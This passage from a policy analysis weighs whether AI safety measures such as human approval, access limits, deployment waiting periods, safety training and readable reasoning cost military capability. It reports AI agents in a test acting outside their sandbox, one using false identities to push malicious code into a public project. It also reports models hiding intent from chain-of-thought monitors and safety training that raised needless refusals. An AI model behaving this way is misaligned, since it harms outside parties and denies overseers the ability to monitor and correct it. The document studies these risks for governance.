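A military can also let a system keep a tool or permission but require a person to approve each use. How much this limits the system depends on how often it needs approval, how long people take to respond, and what else it can do while it waits.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that, in the company's simulations of office work on a computer, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol about 75. If GPT-6 Astra had to stop seven times in each task and wait five minutes each time for approval, the 35-minute delay would cancel its gain in speed over the older model working without interruption. It would still succeed more often, at 72.6 per cent of the test against 65.7.

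Waiting for approval reduces output less if the agents have other tasks to turn to. Output is then limited by the officer's attention. Suppose each approval takes two minutes and each task needs five approvals. One officer can handle six tasks an hour, as many as four agents would complete unsupervised. If the military runs 100 agents, they could complete 150 tasks an hour unsupervised, so requiring approval from one officer cuts their output by 96 per cent.

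With a narrower rule, the 100 agents would lose very little output. If only one task in 20 includes an action serious enough to need approval, and each of those tasks needs just one approval, the same officer can keep up with 600 tasks an hour. The approval figures are invented, but they show how people can disagree in good faith about how much human oversight slows work, because they may be imagining different rules.

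In combat, waiting for human approval can sharply reduce what a weapon system can do once the delay passes a certain length. Suppose a launcher stays in place for six minutes after a drone spots it. If the system needs one minute to recognise the launcher and a missile needs three to arrive, an officer has two minutes to decide. The army loses no targets if the officer takes 90 seconds, but it misses every launcher of this kind if the officer takes three minutes. And if the enemy jams the radio link, a drone that needs approval to fire can't attack at all.

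Requiring a person to approve a major military operation adds almost no time, because staff officers already spend days or weeks planning it. This may partly explain why the American and Chinese presidents could agree in November 2026 to keep people involved in major operations. A similar promise about defence against incoming missiles would require both countries to give up much more.

### An internet connection that mattered

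The strongest recent evidence that an AI's tools and permissions can matter for safety comes from a test that went wrong. *Incident Report*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a cybersecurity exercise in July 2026. The institute gave AI agents a simulated network to attack and ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents access to the open internet, partly so that they could download tools and partly because a human attacker would have it. It also switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

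In 10 of the runs, agents acted outside the simulation against real people and organisations, 19 times in all. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press for its approval. A project maintainer rejected the code, and the institute has found no resulting harm. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, across nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

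No agent tried to break out of the sealed environment that separated the exercise from AISI's other systems. All 19 actions went through a connection that AISI had opened on purpose, and they couldn't have happened without it. The connection alone doesn't explain them, since 112 runs had no such actions. In some runs AISI had set the task up wrongly, and the agent believed it couldn't succeed within the rules. But agents also took such actions in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

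Least privilege would have let the agents download the software they needed but stopped them from opening accounts or writing to strangers, with little effect on their assigned task. But the institute also wanted to learn what the models could do under the conditions a real attacker has, and narrower access makes that test less realistic. The problem would be harder for a military cyber unit, which may want an AI to act on other people's networks.

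The institute nevertheless now requires a reason to allow internet access, which used to be the default in this kind of test, and has added live monitoring. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests while several teams worked on security, and could resume most of its testing around 1 October, about two months after the incident. The new controls did hold up testing, although mostly because they had to be built in a hurry.

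The incident also shows how people can misjudge the safety benefit of a limit. The institute had accepted the risk of open access with earlier models and admits that it didn't revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. In the small model of misreporting, s is the benefit the institute could expect from restricting access, and it had grown without the institute noticing. A defence ministry that wanted the access for military reasons would probably be slower to notice than this institute, whose whole purpose is safety and which had no enemy to beat.

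### Does the capability remain when access is withdrawn?

People who think safety and restraint can be separated have a good reply to much of this. Commanders can lift a limit on autonomy, tools or permissions if war breaks out, so the country gives up only convenience in peacetime. On this view v is small, and the state has little reason to lie about the limit.

The reply works well for permissions that are software settings. OpenAI tripled a score by changing only two of them. It works less well for a connection that nobody has built. An army that has never connected its AI system to its missile launchers would have to design the connection, test it and train crews to use it, perhaps while under attack. Even with an excellent model, that army has given up more than convenience, though less than a country whose developers designed their systems not to act as agents.

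A government that wanted to keep its options open would therefore build the link between the AI system and its missiles, rehearse with it and leave it switched off. It could then truthfully report that no AI system controls its missiles. This would reassure rivals somewhat, because a disconnected system can't start a war by accident on an ordinary day. It would reassure them much less in a crisis, when the government might reconnect the system within minutes and a malfunction would be most dangerous.

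So the limits that states can most easily report honestly may reassure rivals least. A country that never built the link would reassure its rivals more, because they would have some warning before it could change course. But it would also have given up more, and it would have a stronger motive to build the link in secret.

### Pressure to widen access

A limit that takes away little of an AI system's usefulness today may take away more later. Stix and colleagues expect developers and governments to give AI systems more affordances and permissions over time, because a more capable system can do more with them. Competition adds to the pressure to loosen limits, especially where the winner might take everything. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a short summary of the framework, therefore treats the limits as useful now but likely to erode.

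Suppose that the targeting assistant is right about 70 per cent of the launchers it reports. Out of 1,000 reports, 300 are wrong, and nobody would let it fire without an officer's approval. A later version is right 99.9 per cent of the time. The officer now has one mistake to catch in 1,000 reports, but each approval takes as long as it did before. Commanders who look at the record might conclude that requiring approval mostly causes delay.

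Their conclusion may be correct for ordinary mistakes, but an approval rule also guards against rare failures that don't appear in the record, such as a fault that affects every copy at once or a system that pursues some aim of its own after behaving well for a long time. The later version is more capable, so such a failure could do more damage. Keeping the officer might then improve safety more than it did before, even though commanders could see almost no benefit. The state would then be in the same position as the sceptical military, with a growing motive to misreport.

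Stix and colleagues call the end of this process a state of vulnerability, in which some AI system has, or could obtain, enough ability and access to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. People might create this state by granting access step by step, for reasons that seem sound each time. A sufficiently advanced system might also obtain the access itself, by exploiting a technical weakness or persuading someone to help.

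The British test is a small preview of that last possibility. The agent that used false identities was trying to win a person's approval, the same safeguard an officer provides in a military system. It failed, but AISI concedes that in several cases it failed only narrowly and because people were vigilant. In a later analysis, AISI (2026) concludes that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. For a military system, that standard favours cutting a dangerous connection over asking a person to supervise it. Cutting the connection is safer against a persuasive or deceptive system, but it gives up more wherever the connection was useful.

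## Does holding back new models slow the growth of capability?

Deployment gating means forbidding the use of a new model until it has passed set tests or a set time has gone by. When people did all the research, a gate delayed the benefits of one model but had little effect on the next. Now AI models help build their successors. If researchers can't use their newest model for two months, they make slower progress on its successor. That successor then arrives later, which delays its help with the model after that.

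In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. The evaluation organisation METR later estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

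Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share of the speed-up below half. A company whose researchers work faster has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments, and that computing power accounts for part of the speed-up. Tadepalli uses an equation in which progress is proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45. If a new model doubles research labour while computing power stays the same, progress speeds up by about 46 per cent. Taking the model away would therefore slow progress by about a third, not by half. On this view, holding back new models still slows research, but limiting research computing power slows it more than METR's figure suggests.

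### Release, internal use and training

A developer can gate the public release of a model, its use inside the company, or the training of the next one.

Holding back a new model from public release costs the company sales, and a new model earns the most in the months just after release. But the company can still use the model for research, which might even speed up because releasing a model takes a lot of work. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) says this work includes filters against misuse, legal checks, arrangements with cloud companies, and extra training for tasks that AI research doesn't need, such as designing slides. He expects the leading companies to keep their best models to themselves for longer as progress accelerates. Rivals who judged a country by its public models would then underestimate it.

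Patel argues that a model too dangerous to release to the public is also too dangerous to use in building its successor, and would let companies use a model that way only after the public has had access to it for 90 days. The argument is strong if the worry is poor monitoring, since a company that can't catch its model misbehaving with customers is unlikely to catch it tampering with the next model's training. It is weaker if the worry is misuse, because a company's own researchers are unlikely to ask for help with a biological weapon. A military wouldn't release its models to the public, but it could still bar its AI researchers from using any model that is unfit for its soldiers.

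A gate on internal use directly affects the loop in which AI improves AI. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes a gate that covers every saved version of a sufficiently capable model. The developer files a fingerprint of each version with an auditor and may then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed number of days. A narrower rule, the waiting period, forbids only the use of a new model to improve later ones, also for a fixed number of days.

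A gate on training would stop the developer from starting or continuing work on the next model. annawang decided against this for two reasons. Developers might submit fewer versions for testing if each submission halted their training. Research methods would also keep improving during the halt, so the next model could be a bigger jump when training resumed.

### What did Amodei propose?

In his September essay, Amodei calls for more time before AI reaches critical levels of capability. He says that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Now that researchers can study current models to learn about those dangers, he believes that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk.

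In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned this into five principles for legislation. One would slow the use of AI to improve AI. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The essay still rejects a halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

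Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted time to protect the model against theft and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it does what its developers intend. No safety incident prompted the delay. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and their models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

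### How much later would powerful AI arrive?

Within a day, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effects in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's forecasting model to make their own estimates in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. The table also includes an estimate for a cap on computing power from Larsen and Dean (2026), *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*.

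| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
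| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Capability research capped at 15 per cent of computing power | The period of very rapid AI-driven progress | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

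In the forecasting model, AI systems do part of the research and help judge which experiments to run, and better research produces better systems. Computing power grows along a fixed path, however fast research goes. Lifland assumes that the waiting period starts in January 2027, stays in force throughout, and applies to every small improvement in a company's models. Amodei's rule would cover only significantly more capable models, so companies could use small improvements immediately and the actual delay would probably be shorter.

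Lifland's figures are medians of wide ranges. Gould and Bostock's results look similar partly because they come from the same forecasting model, so they aren't independent confirmation. Changing one assumption can move the model's dates a long way. The model assumes that with each year of progress at the 2025 pace, AI's research judgement improves by three standard deviations, roughly the distance from an average researcher to the best of several hundred. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) built a variant in which one part of that judgement, knowing whether a measured gain will hold up in real use, improves only a sixth as fast. This moves the forecast date for automating nearly all white-collar work from June 2027 to February 2029.

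### Why does research continue during the wait?

Gould and Bostock say their figures are modest because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the newest one. As a simplified illustration, suppose that progress is proportional to the power of the AI doing the research, and that this power would double every six months without any rule. A doubling would take eight months if all research stopped for two months after each doubling, but about 7.3 months if research continued with models at least two months old.

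The same calculation shows that a delay can grow longer than the wait that causes it. If each doubling takes 7.3 months instead of six, four doublings take about five months longer, although the wait is only two months.

A waiting period also has a larger effect when progress is fast, because a two-month-old model is then further behind. If power would double every two months without a rule, the two-month wait stretches each doubling to about 3.1 months. That is 56 per cent longer, compared with 21 per cent in the slower case. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* treats this as an advantage, since progress is most dangerous when it is fast. People who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development have less reason to object, because they should expect the rule to slow progress only a little.

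Anthropic's pretraining delay, by contrast, postpones one training run. Researchers can use their existing models and improve their methods in the meantime, so the run should start from a better position in January. Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low. Even so, a 14-day wait for every new model would have a larger effect than a single six-week delay. Amodei can still be right that six weeks is substantial for one company in a close race, since a late product can lose customers to a rival even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have otherwise.

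### Which gates are restraint?

These differences matter to an agency that wants to certify safety without asking for restraint. A rule against releasing military models to the public would hardly slow a military, since it would keep them secret anyway. Requiring it to wait 14 days before using a new model for research would delay it by a few weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days could delay it by several months, and a longer wait would delay it further. The AI Futures Project tentatively suggested in August 2026 that companies should do AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier.

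The longer waits are meant to restrain capability. Amodei calls the waiting period a speed limit, and the September essay values slower progress because it allows safety research. Gould and Bostock object that the rule restrains too little to serve its purpose, since four months falls well short of the year or two Amodei hoped to gain.

A country could also try to lower risk by having AI companies move computing power from customers to safety research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. If the extra power for safety research comes from customers, new capabilities arrive on the same dates. In the main scenario, the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 per cent, and moving customers' computing power to safety research early on lowers it to 51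 per cent. That is within one percentage point of the result from the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research, under the same limit on what customers lose.

The percentages depend on Gan's assumptions, but the result is a useful counterexample to the claim that every effective safety practice slows the growth of capability. Safety still requires a sacrifice, because customers get less service. In a military, the forces already using its AI take the place of customers. Taking computing power from them would keep the next model on schedule but weaken them now.

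A long waiting period also gives a state a strong motive to cheat. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months. If both countries accepted a 60-day wait and one secretly ignored it, that country could gain about four months on the path to superintelligence, by Gould and Bostock's estimate. A gain that large could double a four-month American lead if the United States cheated, or erase it if China did, so v would be very large in the small model of misreporting. Cheating would be difficult to detect because a finished model doesn't show which earlier models helped to build it. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that outsiders couldn't verify even a rule on internal use without checking what the developer's computers were doing.

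### Scaling policies as conditional pauses

The idea of holding back a model until it meets a safety standard predates Amodei's proposal. In a responsible scaling policy, a developer states publicly how capable an AI it can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would stop training or using stronger models until those protections improved. In 2023 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called such policies "pauses done right". He argued that anyone who wants a pause presumably has some condition in mind for ending it, and that a scaling policy specifies that condition in advance.

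Hubinger also thought that companies would accept these policies more readily than an immediate pause, because the strictest conditions would apply only to future models and companies give up future gains more willingly than present ones. Critics replied that nobody knew how to test whether a very capable model was safe, and that a policy full of measurable conditions might create false confidence. Hubinger agreed that the tests didn't exist yet and wanted the policies to leave an explicit gap for them.

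A scaling policy can be a routine safety rule or a ban on stronger AI, depending on the conditions developers must meet to resume. For an agency that certifies safety, those conditions matter more than the policy's name. If developers can meet them in a month, the policy is a short test. Hubinger expected that even a complete stop to AI development, if it ever came, would probably be a scaling policy with conditions that were almost impossible to meet.

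Other companies adopted similar policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting deployment and for halting development among the features such policies share. In the third version of its policy, from February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop on its own if its protections fell behind. It separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it recommended for the whole industry.

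Hubinger's reason for expecting companies to sign up also helps explain why such a promise is hard to keep. Once the future models arrive, a company that stops has to give up immediate gains. Similarly, a state could sign a certificate that required no sacrifice for years, then find that v had risen sharply just as the requirement took effect.

The six-week delay shows that a company may still hold back without a binding promise. Anthropic decided that its next generation of models needed a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, and delayed training to work on both. That is close to what Hubinger described, except that the company chose both the standard and the timing. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) report that Hubinger has since argued for blocking internal use to slow development. They consider limits on research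 computing power about as good or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two.

### Is a gate only a test period?

Supporters of safety certificates could reply that a gate only gives people time for testing that any careful military would do anyway. If so, the rule slows development only when the required wait is longer than that testing. Suppose a defence ministry would test a new model for 40 days before letting it work on the next one. A 14-day wait would then add no delay, and a 60-day wait would add 20 days. The estimates in the table would overstate the delay for this ministry, because they compare the waiting period with immediate use.

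This reply works for short waits and cautious governments, but it becomes weaker as models improve. annawang suggests a starting period of 10 days that might rise to 90, because more capable models may have faults that take longer to find, such as problems that arise only when many copies work together or when a model works on a long task. Faster progress also makes each day of testing a bigger delay. If AI advances twice as fast as before, a 90-day wait keeps a model out of research during what would once have been 180 days of progress.

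A model can also fail its test. If a ministry finds a serious fault on the last day, a rule that sets only a minimum number of days still lets it use the model. If the rule requires the model to pass, the wait has no fixed end. An agency could, for instance, approve a model once it accepted a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for a given use. A country that couldn't make that case would have to wait, as under the staged approval that Carlsmith favours. That limits capability, but a test would offer little protection if it couldn't keep a dangerous model out of use.

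A state could also avoid the wait by understating what its new model can do. annawang's rule covers a model only if it is substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait. The developer initially decides whether a model meets that test and faces a penalty for wrongly exempting one. A military that could plausibly describe a big improvement as a small one could start using the model for research immediately.

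### What would a military lose in a crisis?

If war threatened on the tenth day of a 60-day wait, Amodei's rule would still let the country give its military the newest model, because the wait only restricts using that model to improve later ones. The military would lose some progress on the next model, but that would matter little in a crisis lasting two weeks.

Under a broader gate like annawang's, commanders would have to use the previous model. If that model is two months older and the country leads its rival by four to eight months, the country temporarily loses between a quarter and a half of its lead. It would still be ahead, but a country level with its rival would fall two months behind if the rival ignored the rule. That delay might make little difference to a system that plans supply convoys, but it could matter a great deal in cyber defence if the rival's newer model can find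 weaknesses that the older one misses.

A country with more computing power could partly make up for an older model by running more copies of it. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and argues that this advantage matters more than a few months' lead in research. America could use some of that computing power to run AI workers for its military. China has less computing power to compensate with, so the same gate could reduce its capability much more than America's. But running more copies may not help if the older model can't do the task at all.

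annawang's proposal includes an emergency exception. An auditor may release one named version early to deal with a specific incident, such as a harmful AI that a newly corrected model could stop, and a standards body then confirms or revokes the decision. This suits a civilian accident. In a war, neither side would wait for an international auditor's permission, so governments would probably insist on a right to open the gate themselves. That right would lower the cost of the rule, but it would also let an untested model into service when a mistake could do the most damage.

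Releasing a held-back model when war breaks out gives commanders that model, not the stronger one that faster research might have produced by then. Because a year of slowed research can't be undone that day, a rule that slows research reassures rivals more but is also more tempting to break in secret. The same is true of a decision never to connect an AI system to missiles. Some of the lost progress may be recoverable. The AI Futures Project warns that a long international slowdown could leave countries with large stocks of computing power unused for capability research. If the agreement collapsed, they could switch it all to that research at once, and AI might then advance dangerously fast.

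## Can a model be trained to be safer without becoming weaker?

Besides limiting a finished model's tools or delaying the next model with waiting periods, developers can also try to build in safety through training. If training kept a model under control without making it worse at anything else, a commander would gain nothing by skipping it, and a government would have no reason to lie about it. That would make v zero in the small model of misreporting.

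Researchers use the terms "safety tax" and "alignment tax" for any performance, money or time lost in making a system safe. Experiments suggest that the loss from safety training depends heavily on how developers do the training, although *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as a loss that such training "will inevitably" cause.

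Early research on the tax covered training from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give answers people prefer. According to the survey, Lin and colleagues found that this training made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and general questions, and that blending models recovered much of the loss. More recent studies cover reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

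### One model's tax, worked out

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, trained the reasoning model s1.1-32B to refuse harmful requests. They made two versions, each trained on 1,000 examples. In the DirectRefusal examples, the model thinks briefly and refuses, while in the SafeChain examples it reasons at length first. They tested each version on competition mathematics (AIME24), graduate-level science (GPQA) and a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH500), and counted its harmful answers to 1,000 new harmful questions. All figures in the table are percentages.

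| Version | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8 |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8 |

The tax is the average score before safety training minus the average score after it, or zero if the score went up. SafeChain's tax is 63.40 − 56.31 = 7.09 points. Harmful answers fell by 29.6 points, so the model lost about 2.4 points of reasoning for each 10-point fall. DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but its tax was 30.91 points, or about 5.2 for each 10-point fall. After DirectRefusal, the model did worse on these tests than it had before it learned to reason.

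SafeChain's ten-point loss on AIME24 could be partly luck, because the test has only 30 questions and the loss amounts to three of them. The fall from 91.6 to 48.8 per cent on MATH500 amounts to 214 questions, which is too many to explain by luck.

Reasoning training raised the share of harmful answers from 16.7 to 60.4 per cent. Training that makes a model more capable can therefore undo earlier safety training, and the developer may have to repeat the safety training after each upgrade, losing some capability each time. A safety certificate issued before an upgrade would be weak evidence that the upgraded model is safe.

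### How much of the tax comes from crude methods?

The same safety training can weaken one model far more than another. After training on SafeChain examples, a DeepSeek model's GPQA score fell by only one point. LIMO32B's fell by eight, and it gave slightly more harmful answers than before. The SafeChain examples originally came from a DeepSeek model, and Huang and colleagues suspected that examples do less damage when they resemble what the model would have written itself.

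*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) supports this suspicion. Its method rewrites safety examples in the style of the model that will learn from them. Models trained this way were as safe as models given ordinary training, and their average reasoning accuracy was 30.2 per cent higher than after ordinary training on DirectRefusal and 21.2 per cent higher than after ordinary training on another set of examples. The further the examples were from a model's own style, the more reasoning ability it lost.

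Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, go after the conflict between safety and reasoning directly. Training changes a model in many small steps. At each step their method calculates one change that would improve safety, g_s, and another that would improve reasoning, g_r. If the two point in opposing directions, so that g_s · g_r is negative, the method replaces the safety change with

g_s − (g_s · g_r / |g_r|²) g_r.

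This removes the part of the safety change that would harm reasoning. Suppose reasoning improves towards the east, so g_r = (1, 0), and the safety change points one pace west and two north, so g_s = (−1, 2). The formula gives (0, 2), which keeps the northward part and drops the westward part. The guarantee covers only the immediate effect of each small step, so small losses can still add up.

On a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), the average safety score rose from 44.03 to 92.80, while the average score on mathematics, coding and general knowledge fell from 65.50 to 64.82. A smaller model and a somewhat larger one did slightly better on the general tests than before. But the 7-billion-parameter model's score on one of the two coding tests fell from 39.76 to 33.73, and a ministry that wanted the model for programming would care more about that drop than about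 the average.

Sun and colleagues also trained DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 86.63 to 85.29. The training ran for 500 steps on 1,024 specialised chips, so it requires money and time even where the scores barely change.

Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests, which these scores don't measure. Sun and colleagues tested this with harmless requests that look harmful. The original model refused 4.67 per cent of them. After safety training it refused 47.67 per cent, or 22.33 per cent when the researchers added examples to discourage needless refusals. Safety training could therefore leave a model's mathematics scores unchanged and still make it much less useful to, for example, a doctor asking about poisons.

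### Refusing a request is not the same as staying under control

All these experiments concern refusing harmful requests. One example question from Huang and colleagues asks for a Spanish swear word. The model trained on SafeChain didn't refuse, but it failed to find the right word. Such tests measure whether a model will help a person misuse it, not whether it would resist correction or mislead its operators while pursuing its own aims.

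A military would probably skip much of this training anyway, because it wants help with weapons. If a model refused to discuss explosives, a defence ministry couldn't use it for some tasks at all, and the model's scores on mathematics tests wouldn't reflect that loss.

Better methods made the tax much smaller within two years. The same might happen with training against deception, but researchers would first need a reliable way to score honesty. Sun and colleagues were able to use another AI model to judge whether each answer was harmful. Such a judge would give full marks to a model that behaved well only while being watched, and the measured tax could be zero because the training had achieved nothing.

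### What does readable reasoning cost?

Keeping a model's reasoning readable to people has more to do with loss of control. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that a model can get only so far in one step of computation, so it writes down an intermediate result and reads it back. Developers can search these notes, called the model's chain of thought, for signs that it intends to cheat or deceive. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which covers 24 test environments, found that reading the notes was much more effective in almost every setting than watching only what the model did and said.

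But plain language may be an inefficient way for a machine to think. A model that did more of its reasoning in its internal numbers, which researchers call neuralese, might work faster or need less computing power. Keeping the notes readable could therefore make a model less efficient.

A safer model can need more computing power to do the same work. OpenAI found that a small model that reasons for longer can come close to the capability of a larger model that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor because it writes down more of its reasoning. The small model also uses more computing power and may be slightly less capable, which the company calls a monitorability tax. If the more readable model needed 1.5 times as much computing power per task, a ministry with a fixed stock of chips would complete a third fewer tasks. Answers would also take longer, which could matter more than the chips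 in missile defence.

*CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper, describes rewarding a model when a monitor finds nothing wrong in its chain of thought. A little of this training made models more capable and better behaved, but with too much, they learned to keep their intentions out of the chain of thought and went on cheating. The paper concludes that developers may have to leave the chain of thought largely alone and accept worse behaviour in training, so that it still shows what the model intends.

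Keeping a model's reasoning readable may mean giving up more capability as models improve. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models that predict text better before any further training can also solve more problems without writing their reasoning down. Later stages of training can give models more control over what their notes contain. The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, expect monitoring through the notes to get harder as models become more intelligent. draganover (2026) collects evidence for the same pattern in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*. Better text prediction is one of developers' main goals. If it also makes reasoning harder to follow, a country that insisted on readable notes might eventually have to turn down better models, which would make this safety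 practice a form of capability restraint.

Some evidence suggests that developers can avoid this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) found that extra training restored much of the readability that models had lost, for example after researchers pushed them to reason more briefly. The training also made the behaviour of models that had not lost readability easier to predict on three safety tests. If this worked on the strongest models, the tax might shrink to the cost of one more round of training. Developers would still need to be sure that notes which look more informative really are, since *CoT Monitoring* found that heavy pressure on the notes teaches concealment.

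### What have developers said they would pay?

Developers have said that readable reasoning is valuable, but not how much performance they would give up to keep it. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that such a sacrifice "may become necessary" as models take on higher-stakes work. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the leading developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, recommends against training reasoning to "look nice", but only "all else equal". A company could follow that advice and still abandon readable reasoning as soon as keeping it significantly reduced performance.

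Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper with authors from several rival companies, ask developers to weigh how their decisions affect how readable a model's reasoning is. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sound alarm*, companies might then need to choose an earlier version of a model if a newer one is less transparent. That would be a substantial sacrifice, since the company would leave its best model unused.

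GPT-6 Astra gives some idea of what a company does when it actually faces this choice. In September 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI had built Astra with recurrent depth, a technique that lets a model think further before it writes anything down. Hashim explains that this gets more performance from a smaller, cheaper model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company cared deeply about monitoring and that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a 2023 model. This implies that Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning. Even so, *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's own safety documentation as reporting that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models. OpenAI seems to have accepted some loss of monitorability while limiting how much.

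Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) would have companies publish how they intend to trade performance against monitorability. They would also report how much computation their models can do before writing anything, and outsiders would check the figure. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* calls for research into how much efficiency unreadable reasoning would gain, because that determines whether companies could agree to forgo it. The same number would largely determine v for a military. A ministry might accept a 2 per cent loss of speed to keep monitoring possible, and report it honestly. But if a rival could double the output of every chip by dropping readable reasoning, the ministry would be under great pressure to do the same without disclosing it.

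### Could a country build AI that doesn't act?

Some researchers would avoid the danger by building a different kind of system. In 2025, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposed building "tool AI" instead of AI that combines generality, autonomy and high capability. A tool could be very capable at a narrow job, or broadly knowledgeable but dependent on a person to act. Aguirre hopes such tools could deliver much of what people want from AI.

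The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a related system, Scientist AI, in the same year. One part would form theories to explain what it observes, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. The system would have no goals to pursue in the world. People could use it for research, or to estimate how likely another AI's planned action is to cause harm and block the action if the risk is too high.

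How much a military would lose by using AI only as a tool depends on the work. A targeting assistant that only reports launchers is already close to a tool, so the army would lose little. A system that chases an intruder through a computer network loses most of its value if a person has to carry out each step. Office tasks that GPT-6 Astra now completes by itself would need a person at the keyboard throughout. The largest loss might be in AI research, where a country without AI agents to run experiments would get its next model later.

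If the country used Scientist AI only as a guard, it would give up much less. It could keep its agents, though it would need extra computing power and the guard would occasionally block an action wrongly. But safety would then depend on how well the guard predicts harm, and the country would still have the dangerous agents.

Carlsmith agrees that many useful systems may raise little concern about AI seeking power, including narrow systems and systems with only short-term goals. On this view, picturing AI as moving along a single line of capability is misleading, because restraint can also mean steering towards safer designs. Carlsmith nevertheless guesses that the trade-offs "will bite harder" than advocates of proposals like Aguirre's tend to hope, and warns them not to play the trade-offs down. Carlsmith gives no figures for this, but the effort companies now put into agents suggests that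 customers value autonomy a good deal.

Commanders can quickly reconnect a tool removed from a finished model, but they would need more time to make a good agent out of a model that never learned to act. The difference is smaller than it looks, because a simple program could keep asking a question-answering system what to do next and carry out each answer. The resulting agent would probably be clumsier than one trained for the job, but nobody knows by how much. A state could truthfully declare that it builds only question-answering systems and still keep such a program ready for a war.

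### When safety work makes a model stronger

Safety research can also make a model more useful. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives training from human feedback as an example. Older studies attributed an alignment tax to the same training. Both descriptions are fair, because the training made models somewhat worse at tasks such as translation but much better at doing what people asked. The light monitoring in *CoT Monitoring* is another example, perhaps because a model that can't cheat on a programming test has to write a program that works.

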